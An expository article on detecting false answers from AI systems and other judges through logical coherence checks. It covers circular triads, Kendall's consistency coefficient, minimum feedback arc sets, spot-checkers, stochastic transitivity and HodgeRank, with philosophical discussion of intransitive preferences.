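# Using the logical coherence of comparative claims to detect falsehood without ground truth

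## Checking claims against one another when none can be checked directly

A consistency check can find errors in a set of answers even when nobody knows the correct ones. An examiner asks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then looks for replies that break that relation. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Researchers now apply it to AI systems whose answers people cannot easily verify, such as forecasts of events that have not happened yet.

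Suppose someone who doesn't know the lengths of three rivers, and can't look them up, asks such a system to compare them. It replies that A is longer than B, that B is longer than C, and that C is longer than A. The questioner can't tell which reply is wrong, but at least one must be, because the first two imply that A is longer than C.

Cycles like this also occur where more is at stake. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) described one in clinical trials of three schizophrenia drugs. A system that ranks research plans might produce another, ranking plan A over B, B over C, and C over A. The three cycles have the same form, but only the one about rivers proves that some answer is wrong.

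### Terms

The *ground truth* for a question is its correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A *relational claim* compares or links two or more things, such as "A is older than B" or "rain is more likely than snow". A set of claims is *coherent* if all of them could be true together or, where the claims are probabilities, if a single probability distribution fits them all.

Ordinary comparisons obey two rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) states using ≻ for "better than". The sign can also mean "longer than" or "older than".

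- *Asymmetry:* if A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A.
- *Transitivity:* if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.

The river answers break the rules when taken together. The first two imply, by transitivity, that A is longer than C, which contradicts the third by asymmetry. Three items whose comparisons form a cycle like this are called a *circular triad*.

If the comparisons are also complete, so that for any two items either one exceeds the other or they tie, the items form a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) calls this a *total order*. A finite set of items has a total order exactly when each item can be given a number so that the item with the larger number always wins.

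### The form of a check

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the method in general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the questions, y₁, …, yₙ their true answers, which exist although nobody knows them, and f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) the answers that the system gives. A consistency rule has the shape

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

If the questions stand in relation P, the true answers must stand in relation Q. The examiner only needs to be able to verify P and Q. In the river case, P is that the three questions ("Is A longer than B?", "Is B longer than C?", "Is C longer than A?") compare one quantity, length, in a loop. Q is that the true answers are not all "yes".

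The questions satisfy P, so the true answers must satisfy Q. The system's answers don't satisfy Q, so f(xᵢ) must differ from yᵢ for at least one question, though the proof doesn't show which.

The same template applies to more than cycles. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Argentina cannot win without surviving the group stage, so the forecaster must put its chance of surviving at 50% or more, whatever Argentina's real prospects. A check can also link a comparison to a pair of numbers. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models which of two rivers was longer and, separately, how long each river was. A model contradicts itself if it gives the Nile the larger figure but picks the Danube as longer, and the models often made contradictions of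 this kind. Lehmann and colleagues chose quantities they could look up, so they could also see that when the two kinds of answer conflicted, the numbers were usually more reliable than the comparisons.

Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception. They call this a preference for soundness. Every violation of such a rule is a real bug, but these rules catch fewer bugs than looser ones, such as "these two answers should normally be close". With looser rules, a person has to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

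### From incoherence to falsehood, and from coherence to truth

If a system's answers are incoherent, it follows deductively that at least one of them is false. This inference requires no assumptions about how the system works, how capable it is or what its training data contained. It holds even if the system answers partly at random, because the answers it gave still cannot all be right. One can reject the conclusion only by denying that the coherence rule applied to the questions.

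Concluding that answers are true because they are coherent is an inductive inference, and a risky one without further assumptions. Suppose a system knows no river lengths and, when asked which of two rivers is longer, always names the more famous one. Because fame gives every river a score, its answers form a perfect total order with no cycles, but they rank the rivers by fame rather than length. This example is only slightly exaggerated. Lehmann and colleagues found that popularity influenced the choices of models of every size they tested, though less strongly than the order in which the question named the two rivers.

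Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in gpt-4o, an OpenAI model, which made the same mistakes however they phrased the question and in whatever language they asked it. An examiner who only reworded questions would have seen consistent answers and might have mistaken them for knowledge. When Wolfram and Schein used substantially different prompts that drew on the same underlying information, the answers often conflicted. How strongly a passed check supports the answers therefore depends on which checks the examiner tried, and on whether the answers had independent errors (one answer being wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong) or shared a systematic one.

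One counterexample is enough to show that a system is incoherent, but Fluri and colleagues point out that, for most properties, it is hard to show that a system is coherent across all the questions someone might ask. In practice, the examiner knows only that the system has passed the checks so far. Calling the system coherent therefore means generalising from a sample, and whether its claims are true is a further question.

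### Facts and preferences

The deduction works for rivers because each river has a fixed length, regardless of what the examiner compares it with. If L is length, the three replies imply L(A) > L(B) > L(C) > L(A), and hence L(A) > L(A), which is impossible. The same deduction works for dates and probabilities, which are also numbers on a single scale.

Preferences can form a cycle without any report of them being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry retells an example from the philosopher George Schumm about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls are equally attractive. The buyer also prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. All three reports can be accurate even if the buyer is irrational and a dealer might make money from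 the cycle by charging for each swap, and no outside fact contradicts any of them.

Donald Davidson disagreed. He argued that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is of "longer than", so somebody whose choices go round in a circle does not have all three preferences. On that view, a cycle of sincere reports would contain a false one. Researchers also dispute whether people really have cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamined data from Amos Tversky's 1969 study and more than 20 others, and argued that unambiguous evidence of cycles in individuals was still lacking. Many apparent cycles may just be people wavering. Neither point lets an examiner treat a cycle of reported preferences as proof of a false claim, as the examiner could with the rivers. Davidson's argument rests on a contested theory of meaning, and people who waver between two options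 they like about equally are not making a factual error.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models to make factual comparisons, of city populations and isotope half-lives, and subjective ones, of jokes and people in moral dilemmas. They found intransitive patterns in all four tasks. Census figures show that some of the city answers were wrong. One model's answers about Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, fitted a mixture of rankings that put it third in some and forty-first in the dominant one. The subjective tasks have no such external check, and Chawla and colleagues interpreted the patterns there as a mixture of outlooks, each coherent by itself. Intransitivity calls for the same caution when AI models judge written answers. When *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models on which of several long answers to a question was best, the rate of transitivity violations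 ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are good evidence that the resulting rankings are unreliable, but they don't measure how many statements are false.

### "Better overall"

Research plans fall between rivers and ornaments. "Plan A is better than plan B" sounds like a claim of fact, and people argue about it as if it were one. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'*, argues that such judgments can form a cycle with no mistake in any of them. Take three scientific theories and three criteria of equal weight:

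| Rank | Explanatory power | Support by data | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A, B and C could be three research plans compared on likely benefit, chance of success and cost.

One objection is that counting criteria ignores how large the differences are. Baumann replies with a case that takes size into account. Theory D explains much more than E but is slightly more complicated, and E compares with F in the same way. In each pair the extra complexity is too small to matter, so D is better than E, and E is better than F. Between D and F, though, the two small differences in complexity add up to one large enough to outweigh the gain in explanation, so F is better than D.

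A critic can still insist that each theory has some total amount of goodness, however hard to measure. On his blog Fake Nous, the philosopher Michael Huemer sets out the argument that if "better than" means "has a higher degree of goodness than", it must be transitive because "greater than" is transitive in arithmetic. Baumann answers that this assumes a single quantity behind the separate criteria, and nobody has said what that quantity is. Rachels (1998) also argues against transitivity, drawing on work by the philosopher Larry Temkin, who noted that the factors relevant to comparing A with C may differ from those relevant to comparing A with B. The disagreement is over whether each item has goodness by itself, as it has length, or whether "better" is a verdict on a pair. An examiner who has not settled that question cannot treat a cycle of overall verdicts as proof of falsehood.

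Doubts about transitivity do not extend to asymmetry. Kraut, reviewing Temkin's *Rethinking the Good*, imagines a league of three baseball teams in which A always beats B through pitching, B always beats C through batting, and C always beats A through strategy. The standard that decides which team is better changes from pair to pair. Two teams form only one pair, so the standard cannot change in this way, and A cannot be better than B, all things considered, while B is better than A. A system that prefers plan A when the question names A first, and plan B when it names B first, has therefore contradicted itself even on Baumann's view, provided that both questions asked the same thing.

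### Questions that shift, and relations that are vague

Trials of schizophrenia drugs show why that proviso matters. Heres and colleagues gathered 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors read 30 abstracts of industry-funded trials, with drug names and doses masked, and judged which drug came out ahead. The sponsor's own drug did in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid, which appears to violate both asymmetry and transitivity.

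But the trials did not all make the same comparison. Risperidone's manufacturer tested it at 2 to 6 mg a day, while competitors consistently used higher doses, up to 12 mg in some trials, at which the drug may work less well and patients tolerate it less. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose. "Olanzapine beats risperidone" and "risperidone beats olanzapine" can both be true if each is implicitly limited to the doses, patients and outcome measure in its own trial. Heres and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because testing it would require rerunning a trial without the suspected bias.

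The cycle seems to disappear when the drugs are compared on a single measure. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants, and its main outcome was the change in total score on a standard symptom scale. It ranked olanzapine first, risperidone second and quetiapine third. The ranking is less clear when the question is which drug is better overall. Psychiatric News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?* reports a trial of 3,067 hospital patients in which olanzapine and risperidone again did better than quetiapine on symptoms, but olanzapine caused more weight gain than the other drugs and 95% of the patients on risperidone developed raised levels of the hormone prolactin. The overall ranking depends on how much each of these effects matters, which will differ between patients.

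Vague relations cause a different sort of false alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet the first and last taste nothing alike. "Tastes the same as" is therefore not transitive, and neither is "about as long as". If a system says that A and B are about equally long, that B and C are about equally long, and that A is clearly longer than C, all three claims may be true.

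Even comparisons of river length can be ambiguous, because a river's length depends on which headwater the geographer starts from. For a violation to prove that at least one claim is false, the examiner has to specify the quantity, the unit and the date, and ask for strict comparisons.

### Coherence as a sign of truth and as its definition

"Coherence" also names a philosophical theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines it as the view that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions, usually a set that people believe. Its main rival, the correspondence theory, ties truth to objective features of the world. Consistency checks do not depend on the coherence theory, because they use coherence only as evidence about whether an answer matches the facts, such as a river's actual length.

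Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that because coherence is the test of truth, truth must consist in coherence. If truth were instead a match with objective facts, he reasoned, coherence could not be the test of it, because nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches reality. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible. A good but fallible test can indicate something other than itself, as a thermometer reading indicates temperature. Consistency checks fit Rescher's account because false answers can pass them, but a failure proves that at least one answer is false, provided the rule really applied.

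Bertrand Russell objected to the coherence theory of truth because even a false proposition can cohere with some set of propositions. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" does, for example. Defenders of the theory answer that nobody believes that set. This may be enough to defend a definition of truth, but it is less help to somebody questioning a machine, which can produce a coherent story that no person has ever believed.

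The two views also differ on questions that nobody will ever be able to answer, such as how many sentences Austen wrote on 17 November 1807. On most versions of the coherence theory, no particular number is true, because no number coheres with anybody's beliefs. An examiner running consistency checks assumes that there was a true number, even though it can't be recovered. If a system gives a higher number for that morning than for the whole day, at least one of the two is wrong.

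## What a cycle of comparisons proves, and what it misses

Suppose an examiner asks a system to compare thirty rivers, two at a time. There are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, and any set of three might form a circular triad. The examiner needs a way to count the cycles and then work out how many false claims they prove.

The usual first step is to treat the answers as a directed graph. Each river is a point, and each answer is an arrow from the river the system called longer to the one it called shorter. If the examiner asks about every pair once and allows no ties, n items give n(n−1)/2 arrows. Mathematicians call such a graph a *tournament*, because it could also record a competition in which everyone plays everyone else once. We can therefore say that the river called longer "wins" or "beats" the other. The arguments below assume that the items have a true strict order, as rivers do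 once the examiner decides how to measure them.

### Counting circular triads

A cycle can run through any number of items, but when every pair has been compared, you only need to look for cycles of three, called circular triads. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens a longer cycle until only three items are left. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) conclude in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* that a full set of comparisons fits a single ranking exactly when it contains no circular triads.

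Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, used the number of circular triads, d, to measure how consistent a judge was. Nobody has to inspect the triads one by one to find it. If sᵢ is the number of comparisons that item i wins, then

d = n(n−1)(2n−1)/12 − ½ Σ sᵢ²

The formula comes from counting the triads that are not circular, in which exactly one item beats the other two. An item with sᵢ wins beats both others in sᵢ(sᵢ−1)/2 triads, one for every pair of items it beats. Subtracting the sum of these counts over all items from the total number of triads, n(n−1)(n−2)/6, leaves the number of circular ones. Since the wins of all the items add up to n(n−1)/2, the difference simplifies to the expression above.

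The largest possible d is (n³−n)/24 when n is odd and (n³−4n)/24 when n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistence*, ζ, compares the actual count with that maximum:

ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³−n) for odd n

ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³−4n) for even n

A coefficient of 1 means no circular triads, and 0 means as many as there can be.

A system that answers every question by tossing a coin makes a quarter of all triads circular, on average, because the three comparisons in a triad have eight equally likely outcomes and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. The chance that such a system produces no cycles shrinks quickly as items are added. Six items have 15 comparisons and so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of answers, of which only 720, one for each ranking, contain no cycles.

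| Items | Comparisons | Triads | Most that can be circular | Average for random answers | Chance that random answers are coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 40 | 30 | 0.00001% |

Random answers therefore have an average coefficient of 3/(n+1) for odd n and 3/(n+2) for even n, which is 0.375 for six items and about 0.09 for thirty. With few items, even random answers can produce a fairly high coefficient.

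Kendall and Babington Smith did not allow ties. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends their count of inconsistent triads to judges who may also answer "equal", which raises the maximum. With four items, all four triads can be inconsistent, compared with two when the judge must pick a winner. The extension suits only exact equality, not vague answers such as "about as long".

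### The fewest errors that explain the cycles

Among n items, each comparison belongs to n−2 triads, one for every other item, so a single false claim can make as many as n−2 triads circular. The number of circular triads is therefore not the number of errors, but it does give a crude lower bound, since d circular triads require at least d/(n−2) false claims. With thirty rivers, 56 circular triads prove that at least two claims are false.

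When no two cycles share a comparison, each contains a different false claim, so there are at least as many false claims as cycles. A construction in *Unavoidable patterns* (2008) provides an example. Divide thirty rivers into three groups of ten. Suppose the system ranks the rivers within each group coherently, but says that every river in group 1 is longer than every river in group 2, every river in group 2 is longer than every river in group 3, and every river in group 3 is longer than every river in group 1. Its answers contain 1,000 circular triads, from which we can choose 100 such that no two share a comparison. At least 100 of the 435 answers must therefore be false.

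The best bound of this kind is the smallest number of comparisons whose reversal would remove every cycle. Computer scientists call a smallest such set of comparisons a *minimum feedback arc set*. Reversing all the false claims would give the true order, which has no cycles, so the system must have made at least that many errors. The answers alone can't prove that it made more, because some ranking disagrees with exactly that many of them, and the examiner can't rule out that this ranking is the true one. For the three groups of rivers the number is 100 again, because reversing the 100 comparisons between group 3 and group 1 makes all the answers fit a single ranking.

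Statisticians and voting theorists arrived at the same quantity in other ways. Mass et al. (1995) call it Slater's i, after a procedure published in 1961 for finding the linear order that requires the fewest reversals. Conitzer (2005), in *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates*, treats it as a voting rule that picks the ranking contradicting the fewest majority verdicts.

Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, note that the largest number of cycles that share no comparison never exceeds the fewest reversals needed to remove every cycle. The two numbers are always equal for five items, but with more items the first can be smaller.

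Cycles also can't prove that more than half of a system's comparisons are wrong, even if 80% are. Any answer that contradicts a ranking agrees with its exact reverse, so one of the two contradicts at most half of the answers. Reversing at most half of the answers is therefore always enough to make them consistent, a limit that *Dominant tournament families* (2020) also states.

### Computing the bound

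For six items, a computer can try all 720 rankings. Thirty items have about 2.7 × 10³² rankings, and the shortcuts don't always help, because finding the fewest reversals is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Conitzer proved directly that the problem stays hard when there are no ties. It stays hard even for fairly orderly data. If three judges each supply a coherent ranking and the examiner settles each pair by majority, the majority verdicts can still form cycles, and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that finding the fewest reversals for them is also NP-hard.

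In practice, the difficulty depends on the problem's size and structure. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) covers the closely related Kemeny problem of finding the ranking that disagrees least with a collection of rankings. From about 100 items, a standard commercial solver became unreasonably slow and its running time erratic, unless the researchers first worked out some of the order by other means. Conitzer's shortcut uses groups of items that all have the same results against everything outside the group. At least one best ranking keeps such a group together, so the computer can solve the group separately and then treat it as a single item.

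An examiner who only wants to prove errors can often avoid the hard problem. Any collection of cycles with no comparison in common proves at least one error per cycle, even if a larger collection exists. Bessy, Bougeret and Thiebaut (2018) proved in *(Arc-disjoint) cycle packing in tournament* that finding the largest collection is itself NP-hard. The examiner can get a stronger bound by giving each comparison a fraction of the blame and making the total as small as possible, provided the fractions around every cycle add up to at least 1. This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Song and colleagues place its answer between the largest number of separate cycles and the fewest reversals, so the examiner can round it up to a whole number and claim at least that many errors.

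An approximate ranking can contradict more answers than the best ranking does, so its count can overstate how many errors have been proved. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) gives a polynomial-time method for finding a ranking whose count is within any chosen percentage of the minimum. If the examiner sets that margin at 10% and the ranking contradicts 110 answers, the minimum is at least 100, so the result proves at least 100 errors, not 110.

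### Errors that leave no cycle

All of these bounds can be far too low, and a single error escapes detection exactly when it reverses two items that are adjacent in the true order. Suppose that a system gets every comparison right except one. X is k places ahead of Y in the true order, but the system says that Y beats X. For each of the k−1 items Z between them, the system correctly says that X beats Z and Z beats Y, which closes a cycle with the false claim. Any item ahead of both X and Y beats both, and any item behind both loses to both, so neither kind of item forms a cycle with them. The error therefore creates exactly k−1 circular triads, which is zero when X and Y are adjacent.

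If the system's only error is to call the shortest of thirty rivers longer than the longest, its answers contain 28 circular triads. If its only error is to reverse two rivers that are adjacent in length, there are no circular triads, because the answers form a different ranking that is just as coherent as the true one.

If only one comparison is wrong, it creates no cycle when the two items are neighbours in the true ranking. Of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, n−1 are neighbours, so an error equally likely to fall on any pair would go undetected with probability 2/n, or a third for six items and 2% for a hundred. Real errors are probably missed more often than this, because neighbours are usually the hardest items to tell apart.

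In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) calculated how this affects the coefficient, using a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores. In this model, the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. As the number of items, n, grows, most triads involve items that are far apart and easy to compare, so the share of circular triads falls roughly as 1/n². The coefficient therefore approaches 1, even though neighbouring items are as hard to separate as before.

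Pokharel and colleagues also had three small language models decide which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. Here the share of circular triads stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, which they contrast with the model. The contrast is weaker than it looks because they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same data. A random subset has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the full set, whatever process produced the answers.

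Six items are enough to show how badly the number of errors and the number of cycles can come apart. Let the true order be A, B, C, D, E, F, and suppose that a system gets 13 of the 15 comparisons right but says that F beats A and that C beats B. The items then have 4, 3, 4, 2, 1 and 1 wins. The squares of these add up to 47, so

d = 6·5·11/12 − 47/2 = 27.5 − 23.5 = 4

Six items can form at most 8 circular triads, so the four here give a coefficient of 0.5. That is only a little above the 0.375 that coin-tossing averages, even though the system is right 87% of the time. All four triads contain the claim that F beats A, each with a different third member from B, C, D and E. Reversing that claim removes every cycle, so the bound is one error. The resulting ranking, A, C, B, D, E, F, is coherent but still contains the false claim about B and C.

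If the same system makes four more errors, so that it ranks F above everything, the cycles that revealed its earlier error disappear. Six of its claims are now false instead of two, but all its answers fit the ranking F, A, C, B, D, E. If it gets all 15 comparisons wrong, there are again no cycles, because its answers fit the true order in reverse.

| Answers | False claims | Circular triads | Coefficient | Errors proved |
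|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B–C reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A–F and B–C reversed | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F above everything, B–C reversed | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All 15 reversed | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row illustrates a general symmetry. Reversing every arrow in a tournament reverses each circular triad, so d stays the same, and so does the number of errors that the cycles prove. Suppose a system gets each comparison wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A triad is circular if the system gets only the comparison between its first and last items wrong, which has probability p(1−p)², or gets only that one right, which has probability p²(1−p). The total probability is p(1−p), which also follows from a calculation by Chatterjee and Bhattacharya. It is 9% whether the system is wrong 10% or 90% of the time.

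An examiner can still estimate an error rate from the share of circular triads by assuming that errors are independent, equally common on every pair and rarer than correct answers. None of these assumptions comes from the cycles. The assumption that errors are rarer than correct answers is often reasonable, since few systems that know the lengths of rivers would rank them in reverse. But a system may well misunderstand what makes one research plan better than another, and so rank a whole set of plans in nearly the reverse of the right order.

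A clean result on ten or more items rules out a system that guessed afresh at every question, but the system could still have guessed the whole order at once. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that shuffles the items once, at random, and then answers every question according to that order. Its coefficient is 1, even though its answers reflect no knowledge of the items. Restarting this judge would expose the guessing, because the second shuffle would differ from the first, but the same test would miss a judge with a fixed bias, which would give the same answers again.

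### How many questions a check needs

Asking about every pair takes 4,950 questions for a hundred items and 499,500 for a thousand. A sorting program that chooses which pairs to ask about can rank a hundred items with fewer than 600 questions, but an efficient one such as merge sort skips any comparison whose answer already follows from earlier ones by transitivity. Only those skipped comparisons could reveal a cycle, so the program will produce a ranking with no sign of inconsistency, however incoherent the system is.

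Random sampling keeps the redundant questions. If the examiner picks 40% of the pairs at random, about 6.4% of the triads (0.4 cubed) will have all three comparisons answered, and the share of these that are circular is an unbiased estimate for the full set. Pokharel and colleagues tested this in simulations with thirty items, where the coefficient for the full set was about 0.86. Their estimates averaged close to that even with 20% of the comparisons, although individual estimates varied more.

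Sampling is poor at finding rare errors. If a system compares every pair among a hundred items and makes only one mistake, putting the last item above the first, only 98 of the 161,700 triads are circular. An examiner has to ask about nearly every pair to be sure that the answers are completely coherent, because almost any skipped comparison could close a cycle.

It takes far fewer questions to distinguish a coherent set of answers from a very incoherent one. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) proved that the number of questions need not grow with the number of items. Its test picks a random group of items, asks about every pair in the group and looks for a cycle. If at least 5% of all comparisons would have to be reversed to remove every cycle, a group of some fixed size will contain a cycle with probability at least three quarters, whether there are a thousand items or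 a million. A smaller percentage requires a larger group.

Ergün and colleagues show that each answer contradicted by the best-fitting ranking, the one that contradicts the fewest answers, has its own circular triad, whose third item lies between the other two in that ranking. There are therefore at least as many circular triads as contradicted answers. This result alone doesn't guarantee enough of them for a test that samples a fixed number of triads, because the total number of triads grows faster than the number of comparisons. *Unavoidable patterns* gives the stronger guarantee that if a fixed share of the comparisons would need reversing to remove every cycle, then a fixed share of all triads is circular, so random sampling soon finds one.

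A related problem is how an examiner can check whether a system's finished list is in order. Ergün and colleagues count a list as nearly sorted if removing a small share of its items would leave the rest in order. Two simple tests can miss lists that are far from sorted. Checking random pairs of neighbours fails on lists such as 4, 5, 6, 7, 1, 2, 3, where three of the seven items would have to go but only one pair of neighbours is out of order, and longer lists of this kind still have only one such pair. Checking random pairs from anywhere in the list fails on 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, an example from MIT lecture slides. Half the items would have to go, but in a list of a thousand only about one pair in a thousand is out of order.

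The test that works picks an item at random and runs a binary search for it, as if the list were sorted. Binary search compares the item with the middle of the list, moves to the left half if the item is smaller or the right half if it is larger, and repeats. In 4, 5, 6, 7, 1, 2, 3, a search for 1 starts at the 7 in the middle, moves left and never reaches the 1. Searches for 2 and 3 fail in the same way, while searches for 4, 5, 6 and 7 succeed.

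An item is good if the search finds it. Any two good items must be in the right order, because their searches start at the same place and separate at a middle item that either is one of the two or falls between them in value, so the smaller one lies to the left of the larger. The good items therefore form a sorted list. If more than 10% of the items would have to be removed to leave a sorted list, then more than 10% are not good, and each random search has more than a 10% chance of failing. Thirty searches will then all succeed less than 5% of the time. In a list of a thousand items, each search takes at most ten comparisons, so the whole test takes at most 300. Ergün and colleagues also proved that the number of comparisons any comparison-based test needs must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length.

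The test was designed for sorting programs, where a computer can compare any two numbers without error. An examiner might instead ask a system to list a thousand rivers by length, then ask the same system to make the comparisons in each search. If a search fails, one of the system's answers contradicted its own list, so either the answer or the list must be false. Passing guarantees less than it does for a sorting program, because the proof that good items are in order assumes that if X is smaller than the middle item and the middle item is smaller than Y, then X is smaller than Y. The system's comparisons may run in circles, which would violate that assumption.

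## Repeated and graded comparisons: noise, bias and mixed orderings

A system may answer the same question differently in different sessions. Suppose it says in 70 of 100 sessions that river A is longer than river B, and in the other 30 that B is longer. At least 30 of those answers are false, whichever river is really longer. Cycles can raise this minimum. Suppose the system favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 60 answers to 40. Counting the minority answers for each pair gives at least 120 errors out of 300, but every ranking of the three rivers contradicts at least 140 answers.

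An examiner can't tell from these counts where the errors come from. The system might have a single ordering and be inconsistent only about items that are close together, or it might draw on several conflicting orderings. To distinguish these cases, the examiner needs to know what pattern of answers a single ordering with noise would produce.

### One scale seen through noise

L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. Each time somebody compares two items, each item produces an impression, which varies from one occasion to the next, and the item with the larger impression wins. If the impressions are independent and follow normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, then

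P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each item a single score s and uses a different curve:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

An item that leads by one unit in score wins 73% of comparisons, and an item that leads by two units wins 88%. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes the two models as the probit and logistic versions of the same approach.

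In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Someone who asks each of the three questions once will get a cycle one time in seven, even though the scores behind the answers are coherent. Such a cycle still proves that at least one answer is false, but it isn't evidence of anything more than random variation in the answers.

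Stochastic transitivity uses win rates instead of single answers. Let p(A,B) be the rate at which A beats B, and suppose that p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires p(A,C) to be at least one half.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

If the majority answers violate the weak rule, they form a circular triad, so at least one of them is false. The strong rule can be violated even when every majority answer is true. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 60%. The majorities fit the order A, B, C, but A beats C less often than B does, which violates the strong rule because A ranks above B.

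*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) arranges these conditions in a hierarchy, in which the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both imply the strong rule, which implies the weak one. Thurstone's model implies the strong rule only if every item has the same standard deviation (σ). Suppose a system's impression of river A averages 1,200 km but varies a lot (σ = 500), while its impressions of B and C average 1,100 km and 1,000 km and vary little (σ = 50). Then A beats B 58% of the time, B beats C 92%, and A beats C only 65%. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the system has a single ordering of the rivers and is just less certain about A.

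### More violations than noise would produce

Win rates from a limited number of answers are noisy. If three rivers are so close that the underlying rates are 52%, 52% and 54%, and the examiner asks each question 21 times, the majority answers will form a cycle nearly a quarter of the time. So the examiner has to compare the violations with what one noisy ordering would produce. The usual method is to measure the violations, fit the best single ordering to the answers, use it to simulate many data sets with the same number of askings, and measure the violations in those too. If the real data set contains more violations than almost all of the simulated ones, noise around that ordering is a poor explanation.

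*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) develops a formal test for a whole family of such models and bounds how large a departure must be to be detectable. The bounds depend on which pairs the examiner compared. The paper leaves dependent data for future work, so the examiner should ask each question in a fresh session. A language model that can see its earlier replies may repeat them to stay consistent, which would make its answers dependent.

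Repeating the comparisons also measures stability between runs, which counting cycles cannot do. A judge that produced the same cycles in every run would be perfectly stable but still incoherent. Averaging runs would remove noise, but not a fixed bias like this. In Pokharel and colleagues' housing and emergency tasks, the Llama model was always the most consistent within a run, while the Qwen model produced the most stable rankings across runs.

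### Claims that come with a size

Suppose a system outputs the claims that A is 2 units longer than B, that B is 3 units longer than C, and that A is 1 unit longer than C. All three claims are consistent with the order A, B, C, so there is no circular triad. But the first two imply that A is 5 units longer than C. The differences around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, when they should sum to zero.

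This inconsistency means that the absolute errors in the three claims total at least 4, so at least one claim is wrong by 4/3 or more. We can't tell which one, because the system might have only A−C wrong (it should be 5), only A−B wrong (it should be −2), or only B−C wrong (it should be −1).

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed how to split any set of graded comparisons into a part that fits one set of scores and a part that circulates. The method is now known as HodgeRank. It chooses the scores that make the sum of squared differences between claimed and fitted gaps as small as possible. In the triangle, this spreads the discrepancy of 4 equally, and shifts each claim by 4/3:

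| Difference | Claimed | Part that fits | Part that circulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A−B | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| B−C | 3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| A−C | 1 | 7/3 | −4/3 |

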